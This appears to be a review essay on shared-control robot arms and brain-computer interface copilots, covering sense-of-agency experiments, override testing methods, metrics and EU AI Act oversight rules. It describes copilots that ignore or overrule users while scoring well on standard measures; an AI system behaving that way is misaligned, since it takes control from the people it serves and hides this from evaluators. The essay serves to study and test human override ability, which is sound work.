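| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

Negative errors mean that people judged the interval too short, as binding predicts. Binding persisted with mild help, even though participants' comments suggested they had noticed the help. Of the three steps between levels of help, only the one from mild to medium produced a significant change. Coyle and colleagues suggest there may be a tipping point, up to which a computer can help without weakening the user's sense of agency.

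The evidence for a tipping point is weak. The change was 26 milliseconds, whereas participants' averages typically differed from the mean by 70 to 86 milliseconds, and the test across all four levels only just reached significance (p = 0.05). The tipping point also doesn't match the loss of actual control very well. The high level was the first at which the pointer moved without the user, yet binding was no weaker there than at the medium level. The computer was almost never wrong about the target, so participants had little reason to override it.

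### What binding measures

Coyle and colleagues describe a scientific consensus that binding is a robust measure of the sense of agency. More recently, however, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites *Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022) as questioning whether such measures predict outcomes for users.

Some experiments in Limerick and colleagues' review also show that binding and control don't always occur together. Obhi and Hall had people share a task with a hidden partner. With a human partner, participants showed binding whether or not they knew that they had caused the tone. With a computer partner, they showed none, even for tones they knew they had caused. A user could therefore be in full control of a copilot and show no binding. In Kumar and Srinivasan's experiment, binding weakened as the computer took over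 more of a joystick movement when people missed the target. The pattern was different when they hit it, so binding may partly reflect success.

In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) compared binding for a person's own hand and for a robotic hand. In the first of their two studies, 27 people pressed a key with their own finger, then made a robotic hand press it by imagining a movement of their right hand. Each press caused a tone after a short delay, and participants estimated the delay. The average estimates did not differ between the two hands. Caspar and colleagues concluded that feedback from the muscles is not the most important source of the sense of agency.

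However, there are two opposite differences behind the average. At the shortest delay, 100 milliseconds, people estimated 210 milliseconds with their own hand and 290 with the robotic one. At the longest delay, they estimated 624 and 541. They may simply have been less sure with the robotic hand and guessed closer to the middle of the range. They always used the robotic hand second and were more tired afterwards (6.1 out of 10, against 3.1 after using their own hand). The study also had no condition in which the robotic hand pressed the key by itself. People might have judged the delay the same way if they had only been watching, so similar estimates can't show that they felt they had caused the robotic press.

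The ratings in this study did follow control. After each robotic press, participants rated how far the hand had moved according to their own will. Those with more accurate decoders gave higher ratings, although nobody had told them their accuracy. Their time estimates did not vary with these ratings.

This seems to contradict Evans and colleagues, who found that decoding accuracy hardly mattered. But with an accurate decoder, the robotic hand also moves when the person expects it to, so accuracy and visible success go together. When Evans and colleagues separated the two, participants judged their control by what they saw.

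### Overcoming a force that pushes the wrong way

In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020) measured ratings and binding while a motor pushed people's hands. Twenty-two people moved a handle to one of three targets. In some blocks of trials, the motor briefly pushed the handle towards either the correct target or an incorrect one, with a peak force of 10 newtons. The cursor on the screen lagged the hand by 300 to 700 milliseconds, and participants estimated this delay.

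| Push from the motor | Agency rating (0 to 1) | Mean error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | −56 ms |
| Towards the right target | 0.68 | −78 ms |
| Towards a wrong target | 0.56 | −47 ms |

In a study by Endo and colleagues, people rated their sense of agency highest when the motor did not push them. The study reports that correct assistance strengthened agency, but this is true only in comparison with the wrong push, and even that difference in ratings fell short of significance (p < 0.07). Agency as measured by time estimates was strongest with the correct push, but the type of push had no significant overall effect on the estimates (p = 0.115), and the pattern disappeared at the longest delay. The two measures were only mildly correlated (r = −0.41).

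The blocks in which the machine pushed participants the wrong way are the most useful for studying overrides. Participants failed to reach the right target in only 2.7% of all trials, so even if every failure came from these blocks, they overcame the wrong push about 92% of the time. The push didn't measurably slow them, yet they rated their control lowest in these blocks. People can therefore override a machine successfully and still feel less in control, because they have to work against it.

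The motor never dominated the movement, though, since participants supplied 77% of the effective force when its push was correct and 80% when it was wrong. A motor that supplied most of the force might affect both measures very differently.

### Robot arms with more and less autonomy

In Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, twenty-four people used a joystick to bring a robot arm to a small can, with the robot's share of control (α) set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The system blended only the direction of movement, while the joystick set the speed. At α = 1, a user could still stop the arm by releasing the joystick but had no influence over its direction.

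As α rose, people felt less in control and the arm took shorter paths. Across all attempts, higher agency ratings correlated with longer paths (r = 0.52). Agency ratings did not differ significantly between α = 0 and α = 0.25, or between α = 0.75 and α = 1, so most of the drop came between 0.25 and 0.75.

This is also where users lose the ability to reverse the arm. By the earlier calculation for equal speeds, a user can reverse the arm at α = 0.25 but not at 0.75. The ratings may have reflected this loss, but the robot always had the correct target, so no participant needed to reverse the arm. Some participants still gave ratings above neutral at high values of α, where pushing directly against the robot would have failed.

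Collier and colleagues also tested whether people could tell how much the robot was helping. Participants made pairs of grasps and said which had more assistance, or whether the two were equal. Most answered correctly when the values of α differed by 0.2 or more, but when they differed by 0.1, most said the assistance was equal. On average, participants got three of five pairs right, compared with about 1.7 expected from guessing. These were separate grasps, each with a fixed α, so people might be worse at noticing a copilot whose share rises gradually during one movement.

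To monitor the sense of agency during use, Collier and colleagues propose measuring the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the arm moves. Users tended to rate their sense of agency lower when the angle was larger. But the angle is also close to zero when a robot with complete control happens to move in the commanded direction. A designer who used the angle to check for an override would miss the cases where users don't realise they have lost control.

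In a second part of the study, participants could set α with a dial. The average α was around 0.5 in 54% of the trials, around 1 in 20%, and 0 in 5%. But the dial started at 0.5, and people left α unchanged throughout two thirds of the trials, so many may have accepted the starting value to avoid the extra work.

Nearly all of these participants were choosing help they didn't need in daily life. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries tried both manual control and full autonomy. The autonomous robot took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher for manual control. They also cite a study of robot-assisted feeding in which people tended to prefer modes that took more effort but gave them more control.

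### Which household tasks people wanted to control

Yang and colleagues asked 21 people aged 18 to 34 to imagine using four household robots. One acted autonomously, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one was operated remotely by a hired professional, and one was operated remotely by the user. Participants rated how much agency they would have with each robot from 1 to 5, and ranked the robots for various tasks.

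For watering plants and fetching the mail, most people preferred the autonomous robot or the one they had taught. For feeding a dog or playing a board game with a sick mother, people's most common first choice was to control the robot themselves, but they disagreed about the second choice. Some wanted another person involved, while others distrusted a stranger. For making a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, a large majority wanted to control the robot themselves and ranked the autonomous one last, with one person writing, "I only trust myself here."

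People generally wanted more involvement when the task was riskier, and when a robot was helping them rather than a person. But a remote control is only safer if the user can operate it well, and some participants ranked it lower because they doubted they could.

Yang and colleagues' statistical model predicted agency ratings of 3.4 for the robot under the user's control, 2.5 for the one the user had taught, and 1.5 for the autonomous one. They conclude that people can keep much of their sense of agency over a robot that acts by itself, provided they program it. But the promise of an override may account for some of the difference between the taught and autonomous robots. Participants read that they could take over the robot they had taught if they didn't like what it was doing, whereas the description of the autonomous robot mentioned no such option.

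Nobody in this survey used a robot, so the answers show what people expect to want. They might change their minds after steering a robot for a week.

### Getting the result and being its author

Suppose a person who can't use their arms wants a drink, and a robot fetches the cup after a push in roughly the right direction. On one view, this person has gained independence, because they got the drink without waiting for a carer and with less effort than steering would have taken. The machine made the movement, but that matters no more than a taxi driver doing the driving. Insisting that disabled people steer every centimetre would hold them to a standard that other people, who use lifts and dishwashers, don't have to meet.

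The opposing view is that an outcome is a person's own doing, and their responsibility, only if their actions made a difference to it. If the robot would have brought the cup whatever the user did, the user was just lucky that it brought what they wanted. This matters most when something goes wrong. Limerick and colleagues point out that the human who supervises a semi-automated system often has to answer for its failures. A user who mistakes the copilot's movement for their own may accept the blame for a glass that the copilot knocked over.

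Part of the disagreement is about what "agency" means. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) found that human-computer interaction researchers use the word both for the experience of having caused an outcome and for a person's material influence on a situation. The experiments with the random cursor and the wrong push showed that a user can have either without the other.

People also disagree about how much a person must control. The taxi passenger is independent because they choose the destination and can change it on the way. Someone who values only results should still want the user to control the goal, because otherwise the robot will bring the wrong thing whenever the user wants something it doesn't expect. Someone who values authorship needn't demand control of every joint, because a user who really chose the cup is the author of that choice even if the robot planned the reach.

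Whether people need to control the movement itself remains in dispute, and the answer may depend on the activity. The path of the hand hardly matters when someone is fetching a drink, but in painting or stroking a cat, the movement is much of what the person wants to do. Responsibility may not require control of each movement. Some of Yang and colleagues' participants said that choosing to buy and use a robot would make them responsible for it, even if it acted by itself.

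The experiments can't settle which view is right, because they measure what people experience, not what they should value or be held responsible for. They do limit what designers can conclude from high ratings of control, because people often feel they caused a movement when it goes where they intended. A copilot that ignored its user's input could therefore get high ratings as long as the two shared a goal. Testing whether the user can override the copilot requires giving the user a goal that differs from the copilot's and observing what the machine does.

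Ratings are better evidence of whether people will accept a system. Collier and colleagues warn that a weak sense of agency may lead users to misuse or abandon an assistive robot. Someone who stops using an arm because it feels alien loses whatever control it gave them. The most useful ratings for this purpose would come from disabled people who have lived with a robot for weeks. Most participants in the experiments described here were young and able-bodied, and tried the system for a single session.

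## How to test whether an override works

Two robot arms can have the same success rate even though one gives way to its user twice as often as the other. Suppose an experimenter runs 100 trials with each arm. In 85, the user has to fetch the object that the copilot favours. The other 15 are disagreement trials, in which the user has to fetch a different one.

| | Agreement trials | Disagreement trials | All trials |
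|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 85 of 85 | 5 of 15 | 90 of 100 |
| Arm B | 80 of 85 | 10 of 15 | 90 of 100 |

Override success is the share of disagreement trials in which the user gets the right object. It is 33% with arm A and 67% with arm B. Arm A's low override success is hard to see in the overall success rate because arm A never fails when the user and the copilot agree. The overall rate also depends on the share of disagreement trials. If half the trials were disagreements, arm A would succeed in 67% of all trials and arm B in 80%. If only five in 100 were, an arm that never let the user override the copilot could still succeed in 95%.

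Someone whose wishes are easy to predict might use either arm for months without noticing a difference. The difference matters when only the user knows that the usual choice is wrong, such as when the milk in the bottle has gone off.

### Setting up a disagreement

The experimenter first has to find out which goal the copilot favours, for example by running it on the same scene without user input and recording where the arm goes. If the arm doesn't move without input, the experimenter can read the copilot's goal estimate instead. The experimenter then gives the user a different goal, which the copilot must have no way of seeing. Randomly mixing these trials with ones where the user's goal matches the copilot's keeps participants from preparing to resist the copilot every time.

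Tests should also vary the strength of the copilot's preference. A copilot that gives the bottle a 55% chance of being the goal is easy to overrule, so testing only mild preferences would make the override look better than it is. Some trials should use a goal that isn't on the copilot's list, and others should ask the user to take a different route or freeze the arm partway.

It helps to record whether the arm reached the user's object, the copilot's object or neither. If it often reaches neither, the user may be able to keep the arm from the copilot's object but unable to steer it to their own.

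Disagreement trials measure whether people can override the system when they try, but not whether they would notice the need to, because the experimenter has just told them what to fetch. In a test of noticing, the conflict has to come as a surprise, as it did for the drivers on the test track. Each participant can be properly surprised only about once, so these tests need a new participant for almost every trial.

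A disagreement trial also can't show what caused the arm to change course, because a copilot whose guess keeps changing will sometimes pick the user's object by chance.

### Removing, scrambling and swapping the signal

If the arm fetches the assigned object just as often after the experimenter disconnects the joystick, the joystick input wasn't determining the outcome. The test is easy to run, but the result can be hard to interpret when the system treats a lack of input as an instruction. In *SAPS*, for example, releasing the joystick gives the policy control of the arm. A learned policy may also behave strangely without a joystick signal because it always had one in training.

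Replacing the user's input with random input of about the same strength and rhythm avoids some of these problems. If success falls, the system depends on a meaningful signal, but the test doesn't show how the system uses it. The system might wait for any activity that looks deliberate and then fetch the bottle.

The substitution test, which Li and colleagues ran with monkey recordings, can distinguish these cases. If the arm follows a swapped signal to another goal, the outcome depends on the signal's content.

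Replaying recorded input can underestimate what a user could achieve, because a live user can push harder or pull back when the arm goes wrong. It can also overestimate it, because experimenters tend to use clean recordings from rested users. And it gives no information about effort, because no user is controlling the arm during the test.

### Changes of mind

People also change their goal after the machine has started moving. To test whether an override still works then, the experimenter switches the target at a random moment and plots success against the time left before the grasp. One measure of the point of no return is the time left when success falls to one half.

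Running the same test without the copilot provides a baseline, because people need time to react with or without it. If the point of no return comes 0.6 seconds before the grasp without the copilot and 1.5 seconds before it with the copilot, the copilot has cut the time the user has to change course by 0.9 seconds.

The trial should continue for a while after the user stops pushing. A test that ended at the first correction would have passed MCAS.

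Showing a new target on a screen only approximates a real change of mind. The experimenter's cue is sudden and clear, whereas someone with second thoughts may hesitate first, which weakens their input. A copilot could respond to that weaker input by continuing toward the original goal.

### Time and effort to prevail

An override has two delays. The first runs from when the copilot goes wrong to the user's first opposing input, and depends on how soon the user notices. The second runs from that input until the machine starts to do what the user commands, and depends mostly on the arbitration. *BlenDAgger* reports a delay of the second kind. A designer who sees only the total can't tell whether to give users a better warning or a stronger command.

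To measure effort, experimenters can add up the user's force over the time they push, then compare the total with that for the same reach without the copilot. A limit on force alone, such as the 50-newton limit in the UN steering rules, isn't enough because it ignores how long the user has to push.

Attempts that users abandon should stay in the results. If ten users succeed after four seconds each and ten give up after 20, the average time to success is four seconds, which makes the override look quick. Reporting how many users had succeeded after two, five and ten seconds, out of everyone who tried, is more informative. A later session is also worth testing, because an effort that is easy once may be too much the tenth time in an afternoon.

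### An override that costs a letter at a time

ChatBCI-Assist (2026), a writing system from Rutgers University, has an override that should nearly always work but is slow. The user wears an EEG cap and looks at a screen showing letters and a language model's suggested phrases. The rows and columns of the screen flash in turn. About 300 milliseconds after the chosen item flashes, the user's brain produces a characteristic response, which the computer uses to identify the item.

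Shore News Network's *Rutgers Engineers Build AI System That Turns Brain Signals Into Words* describes a system that lets the user accept a suggestion or keep spelling letter by letter. Spelling "I want water" takes at least 12 selections, including the spaces, while choosing "Give me water" takes one if it is already on the screen.

The time penalty for refusing suggestions is easier to estimate from an earlier version of the system. In *ChatBCI* (Hong, Wang and Najafizadeh, 2024), seven people wrote sentences in 62.14% less time with suggested words than by spelling letter by letter, so a user who refused every suggestion would need about 2.6 times as long. The penalty could well be larger in ChatBCI-Assist, which offers whole phrases.

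According to CHIP.pl, the new system's ten test participants, all healthy, averaged 19.7 characters a minute when they had to reproduce a sentence exactly and 30.7 when only the meaning counted. They were therefore about 36% slower when the exact words were required. The model had written much of the text behind the higher figure, so that figure doesn't mean the system read their brains faster, according to CHIP.pl.

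Neither average shows how hard it is to write something the model doesn't expect. The Rutgers team adapted the model with sample messages about the everyday needs of people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the whole body. Its suggestions are likely to include a request for water, but probably not "I'd rather be thirsty than ask him again". A disagreement trial for this system would assign users unlikely messages to write and count the selections they make, the minutes they take and the attempts they abandon.

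Before the suggestions appear, experimenters should also ask users what they mean to say. A tired person may accept a phrase that is only roughly right, and the system would count this as a success.

### Raising and withdrawing assistance

One level of assistance gives one point on a curve. The experimenter can raise α in steps and run both kinds of trial at each level. With these invented results, agreement trials make up 85% of the total:

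| α | Success in agreement trials | Success in disagreement trials | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 55% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 40% | 78% |
| 0.75 | 92% | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 95% | 0% | 81% |

A designer who looked only at overall success would choose α = 1. That choice raises success by less than three percentage points over α = 0.5 and removes the override entirely.

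Withdrawing the assistance shows what users can still do by themselves, which matters if the override means switching off the copilot. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) warns that immediate task success can conceal excessive dependence. The test needs a measurement from before the assistance began. The paralysed participant in the EEG study never moved a block to its cross without the copilot, so another failure after its withdrawal would not show that he had lost any skill.

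Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a proposal that reports no experiment, recommends both step-by-step assistance curves and controlled withdrawal. Nagarajan is concerned with a copilot that adapts to its user over time and improves its task scores while the user's control shrinks. Nagarajan calls this neuroadaptive overfitting and distinguishes it from a fixed copilot that helps too much.

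Nagarajan's proposed remedy is a supervisory layer that chooses between three modes. Fast assistance immediately completes a word or smooths a movement. Guarded assistance displays alternatives or restricts what the machine may do. Slow assistance asks for confirmation, does nothing or returns control to the user. The layer chooses based on how clear the brain signal is, how uncertain the system is, what is at stake, how tired the user is and what goals the user or clinician has set. Nagarajan leaves the thresholds to each application's designers.

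This could fail in the same way as tying α to confidence. A copilot that is confidently wrong about the bottle, in a task that seems harmless, would probably choose fast assistance. Nagarajan suggests that a conflict with the context should count as uncertainty, which would help if the system detects the conflict. Disagreement trials with a clear signal and a confident copilot would test whether it does. Slow assistance also has a drawback, since repeated requests for approval can become a burden, as Mirsky and colleagues point out.

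Nagarajan also proposes holding the decoded brain signals constant while changing the assistance. For instance, an experimenter could run the same signals through the decoder alone, then add a copilot that completes the user's input, then replace it with one that accounts for uncertainty. Any difference in the outcome must come from the assistance, not from decoding errors.

The method suits a system that reads its signal once, like Li and colleagues' robot, but it suits steering less well because people adjust to what they see. A recording made with one copilot therefore differs from the signals they would have sent with another. In a speller like ChatBCI-Assist, the signal picks a place on the screen, so the same recording would select a different phrase if the suggestions changed.

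### Measuring how far the outcome follows the goal

Override success needs a list of which trials were disagreements. Mutual information doesn't. It measures how much the outcome reveals about the user's goal:

I(G; O) = Σ p(g, o) · log₂[ p(g, o) / (p(g) · p(o)) ]

G is the user's goal and O is the object the arm ends up with. The sum covers every pair of goal and outcome, where p(g, o) is how often that pair occurs, and p(g) and p(o) are how often that goal and that outcome each occur overall. The result is in bits. With two equally likely goals, an arm that always ends up with the object the user wanted scores 1 bit, and an arm whose outcome doesn't depend on the user's goal scores 0. With four equally likely goals, the maximum is 2 bits.

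An arm that always fetches the bottle succeeds 85% of the time if the user wants the bottle 85% of the time, but its mutual information is 0. For arms A and B, assume that there are only two objects, that the copilot always favours the bottle and that every failure ends with the wrong object. If the user wants each object equally often, arm A scores 0.19 bits and arm B 0.32, both well short of 1 bit. Arm A's score is closer to 0, the score of an arm that ignores its user.

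The measure can mislead in three ways. First, it doesn't distinguish an arm that obeys from one that does the opposite, so an arm that always brings the cup when the user wants the bottle, and the bottle when the user wants the cup, gets a perfect score. Checking the success rate reveals this immediately.

The scene can also make a robot appear to respond to a person when it does not. If people always want a cup in the kitchen and a pen at the desk, a robot that recognises the scene and ignores the person will score a full bit. Experimenters can prevent this by assigning goals at random within each scene and calculating the information separately for each scene.

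Small experiments inflate the score. With four goals, four outcomes and 32 trials, it averages about 0.2 bits even if the arm's choices have nothing to do with the user's. To correct for this, one can shuffle the list of goals many times, recalculate the score each time and see how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones.

### What average weights and override counts leave out

An average α is easy to compute from a log file, but it can be a misleading measure of the user's control. Suppose two ten-second reaches both have an average α of 0.2. If α stays at 0.2 throughout and both sides command equal speeds, the user can turn the arm round at any moment. But if α is 0 for the first eight seconds and 1 for the last two, the user can't prevent the grasp.

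The average α can also understate the user's control. In Li and colleagues' system, α is effectively 1 because the policy makes every movement, but the user still chooses the cube through a brain signal.

Logs also contain the number of overrides, and Nagarajan lists override frequency among the measures to report. The count means little unless the evaluator also knows how often the user wanted something else. Ten overrides in 1,000 reaches could come from a user who disagreed with the arm ten times and overrode it every time, or from one who disagreed 100 times and overrode it only ten times.

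Some users stop objecting because it isn't worth the trouble. Hagenow and colleagues imagine a robot that makes excellent coffee and terrible tea, whose owner gradually settles for coffee. As the owner adapts, the log would record fewer overrides. A low count can also mean that the user isn't paying attention or, like many of the drivers who crashed, expects the machine to handle the problem. A high count may mean that corrections don't last, as with MCAS.

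To find out what a low count means, experimenters could ask users, just before the arm moves, which object they want. The answers would show how often users disagreed with the copilot and how often they acted on the disagreement. Asking may make users more attentive, so experimenters should do it only occasionally.

### How many trials are enough

Fifteen disagreement trials per arm are too few to establish a difference between arms A and B, even though the difference looks large. If both arms gave way equally often, a gap at least as big as 5 against 10 would appear in about 14% of such experiments. With the same proportions in 30 trials per arm, 10 against 20, the figure falls to about 2%.

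A perfect result is also weaker than it seems. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

After 15 overrides without a failure, the highest true failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is 18%. It takes 300 failure-free overrides to lower that limit to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

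An override that one person finds easy may be impossible for another, so thirty trials with each of ten people don't count as 300 independent trials. If one user in ten can't push hard enough, a study of ten people has a 35% chance of including none of those users. Even if all ten people can use the override, up to a quarter of all users might be unable to.

### What studies measure now

In Hagenow and colleagues' review of 195 papers, the median number of participants was 10 among studies with more than two. Another 41 papers had fewer than two, usually because the researchers did no user study or only demonstrated the system themselves. Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, which is too short for anyone to get used to the machine or give up on it.

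The most common measure in the review was the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about workload, followed by tracking error, effort, success rate and completion time. Override success wasn't among these common measures. Many papers used their own measures, so some may have tested overrides in ways the review's summary doesn't include.

A copilot can score better on common measures by being hard to overrule. A person who stops resisting it finishes sooner, pushes the controls less and may report a lighter workload. The success rate also rises if the copilot's goal matches the person's in every trial.

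Hagenow and colleagues recommend common benchmarks and mention a few early ones, such as a standard target-reaching task and a simulator for assistive robots. They suggest organising future benchmarks around the main benefit to the user, which their review divides into saving time, reducing input, improving the quality of input and increasing output. The user's ability to disagree with the copilot isn't one of the four, so each benchmark would need added trials to test it. Many existing experiments could add these easily by assigning some participants a goal that the copilot doesn't favour.

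### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" (*Article 14 human oversight*), and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The Act treats overriding and stopping as separate abilities, and a robot arm with only a stop button would not clearly satisfy both. The wording fits advice on a screen, which a clinician can disregard, better than it fits physical actions, because nobody can simply reverse the output once the copilot has pushed a wire into the wrong artery. Whether a stop leaves the machine in a safe state also depends on the moment. An arm can freeze safely above an empty table, but not while tipping hot tea towards someone's mouth. Testers should therefore press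 the stop button at random points in the task, measure how far the machine still travels and check what state it ends up in.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The drivers on the test track showed that awareness may not be enough. Mirsky and colleagues say that handing a decision to a person is ineffective if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

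The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, when a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which would probably include a copilot in a medical robot. Cars and aircraft mostly follow their own legislation.

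The provisions on overriding and stopping set no maximum force, time limit or minimum success rate. Technical standards could fill this gap, and the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists some standards. It is unclear whether any standard specifies an override test. If none does, a manufacturer could point to an override in the design without showing that it works in use.

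Such a test would have to state who the users are, how strongly the copilot favours the other goal, and how much time and effort a user may need. It might require that people with the disability the robot is meant for override the copilot within two seconds in at least 95% of disagreement trials. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need about 60 independent trials without a failure to show this, and more if any failed.
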